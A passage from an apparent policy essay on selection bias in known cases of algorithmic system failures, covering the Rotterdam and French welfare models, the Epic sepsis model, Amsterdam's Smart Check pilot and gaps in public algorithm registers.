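The sample also leaves out systems that their owners never checked. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Other systems stay in use after a bad result, as the Epic sepsis model did at many hospitals. The withdrawn GPT-4o update, by contrast, became well known because ordinary users could see its faults. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that few systems built to "responsible AI" guidelines have had independent journalistic scrutiny.

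Three case reports are enough to show that a system can do well in tests and still need a live check. Smart Check looked fair and accurate in its last tests but was neither in the pilot. But we can't estimate the success rate of outcome gates from the known successes and failures, because publicity affects how many of each become known.

Public registers could reduce this bias if they recorded results as well as plans. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, with an end date of September 2023. Two years later, the entry still described the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and did not mention the pilot's results.
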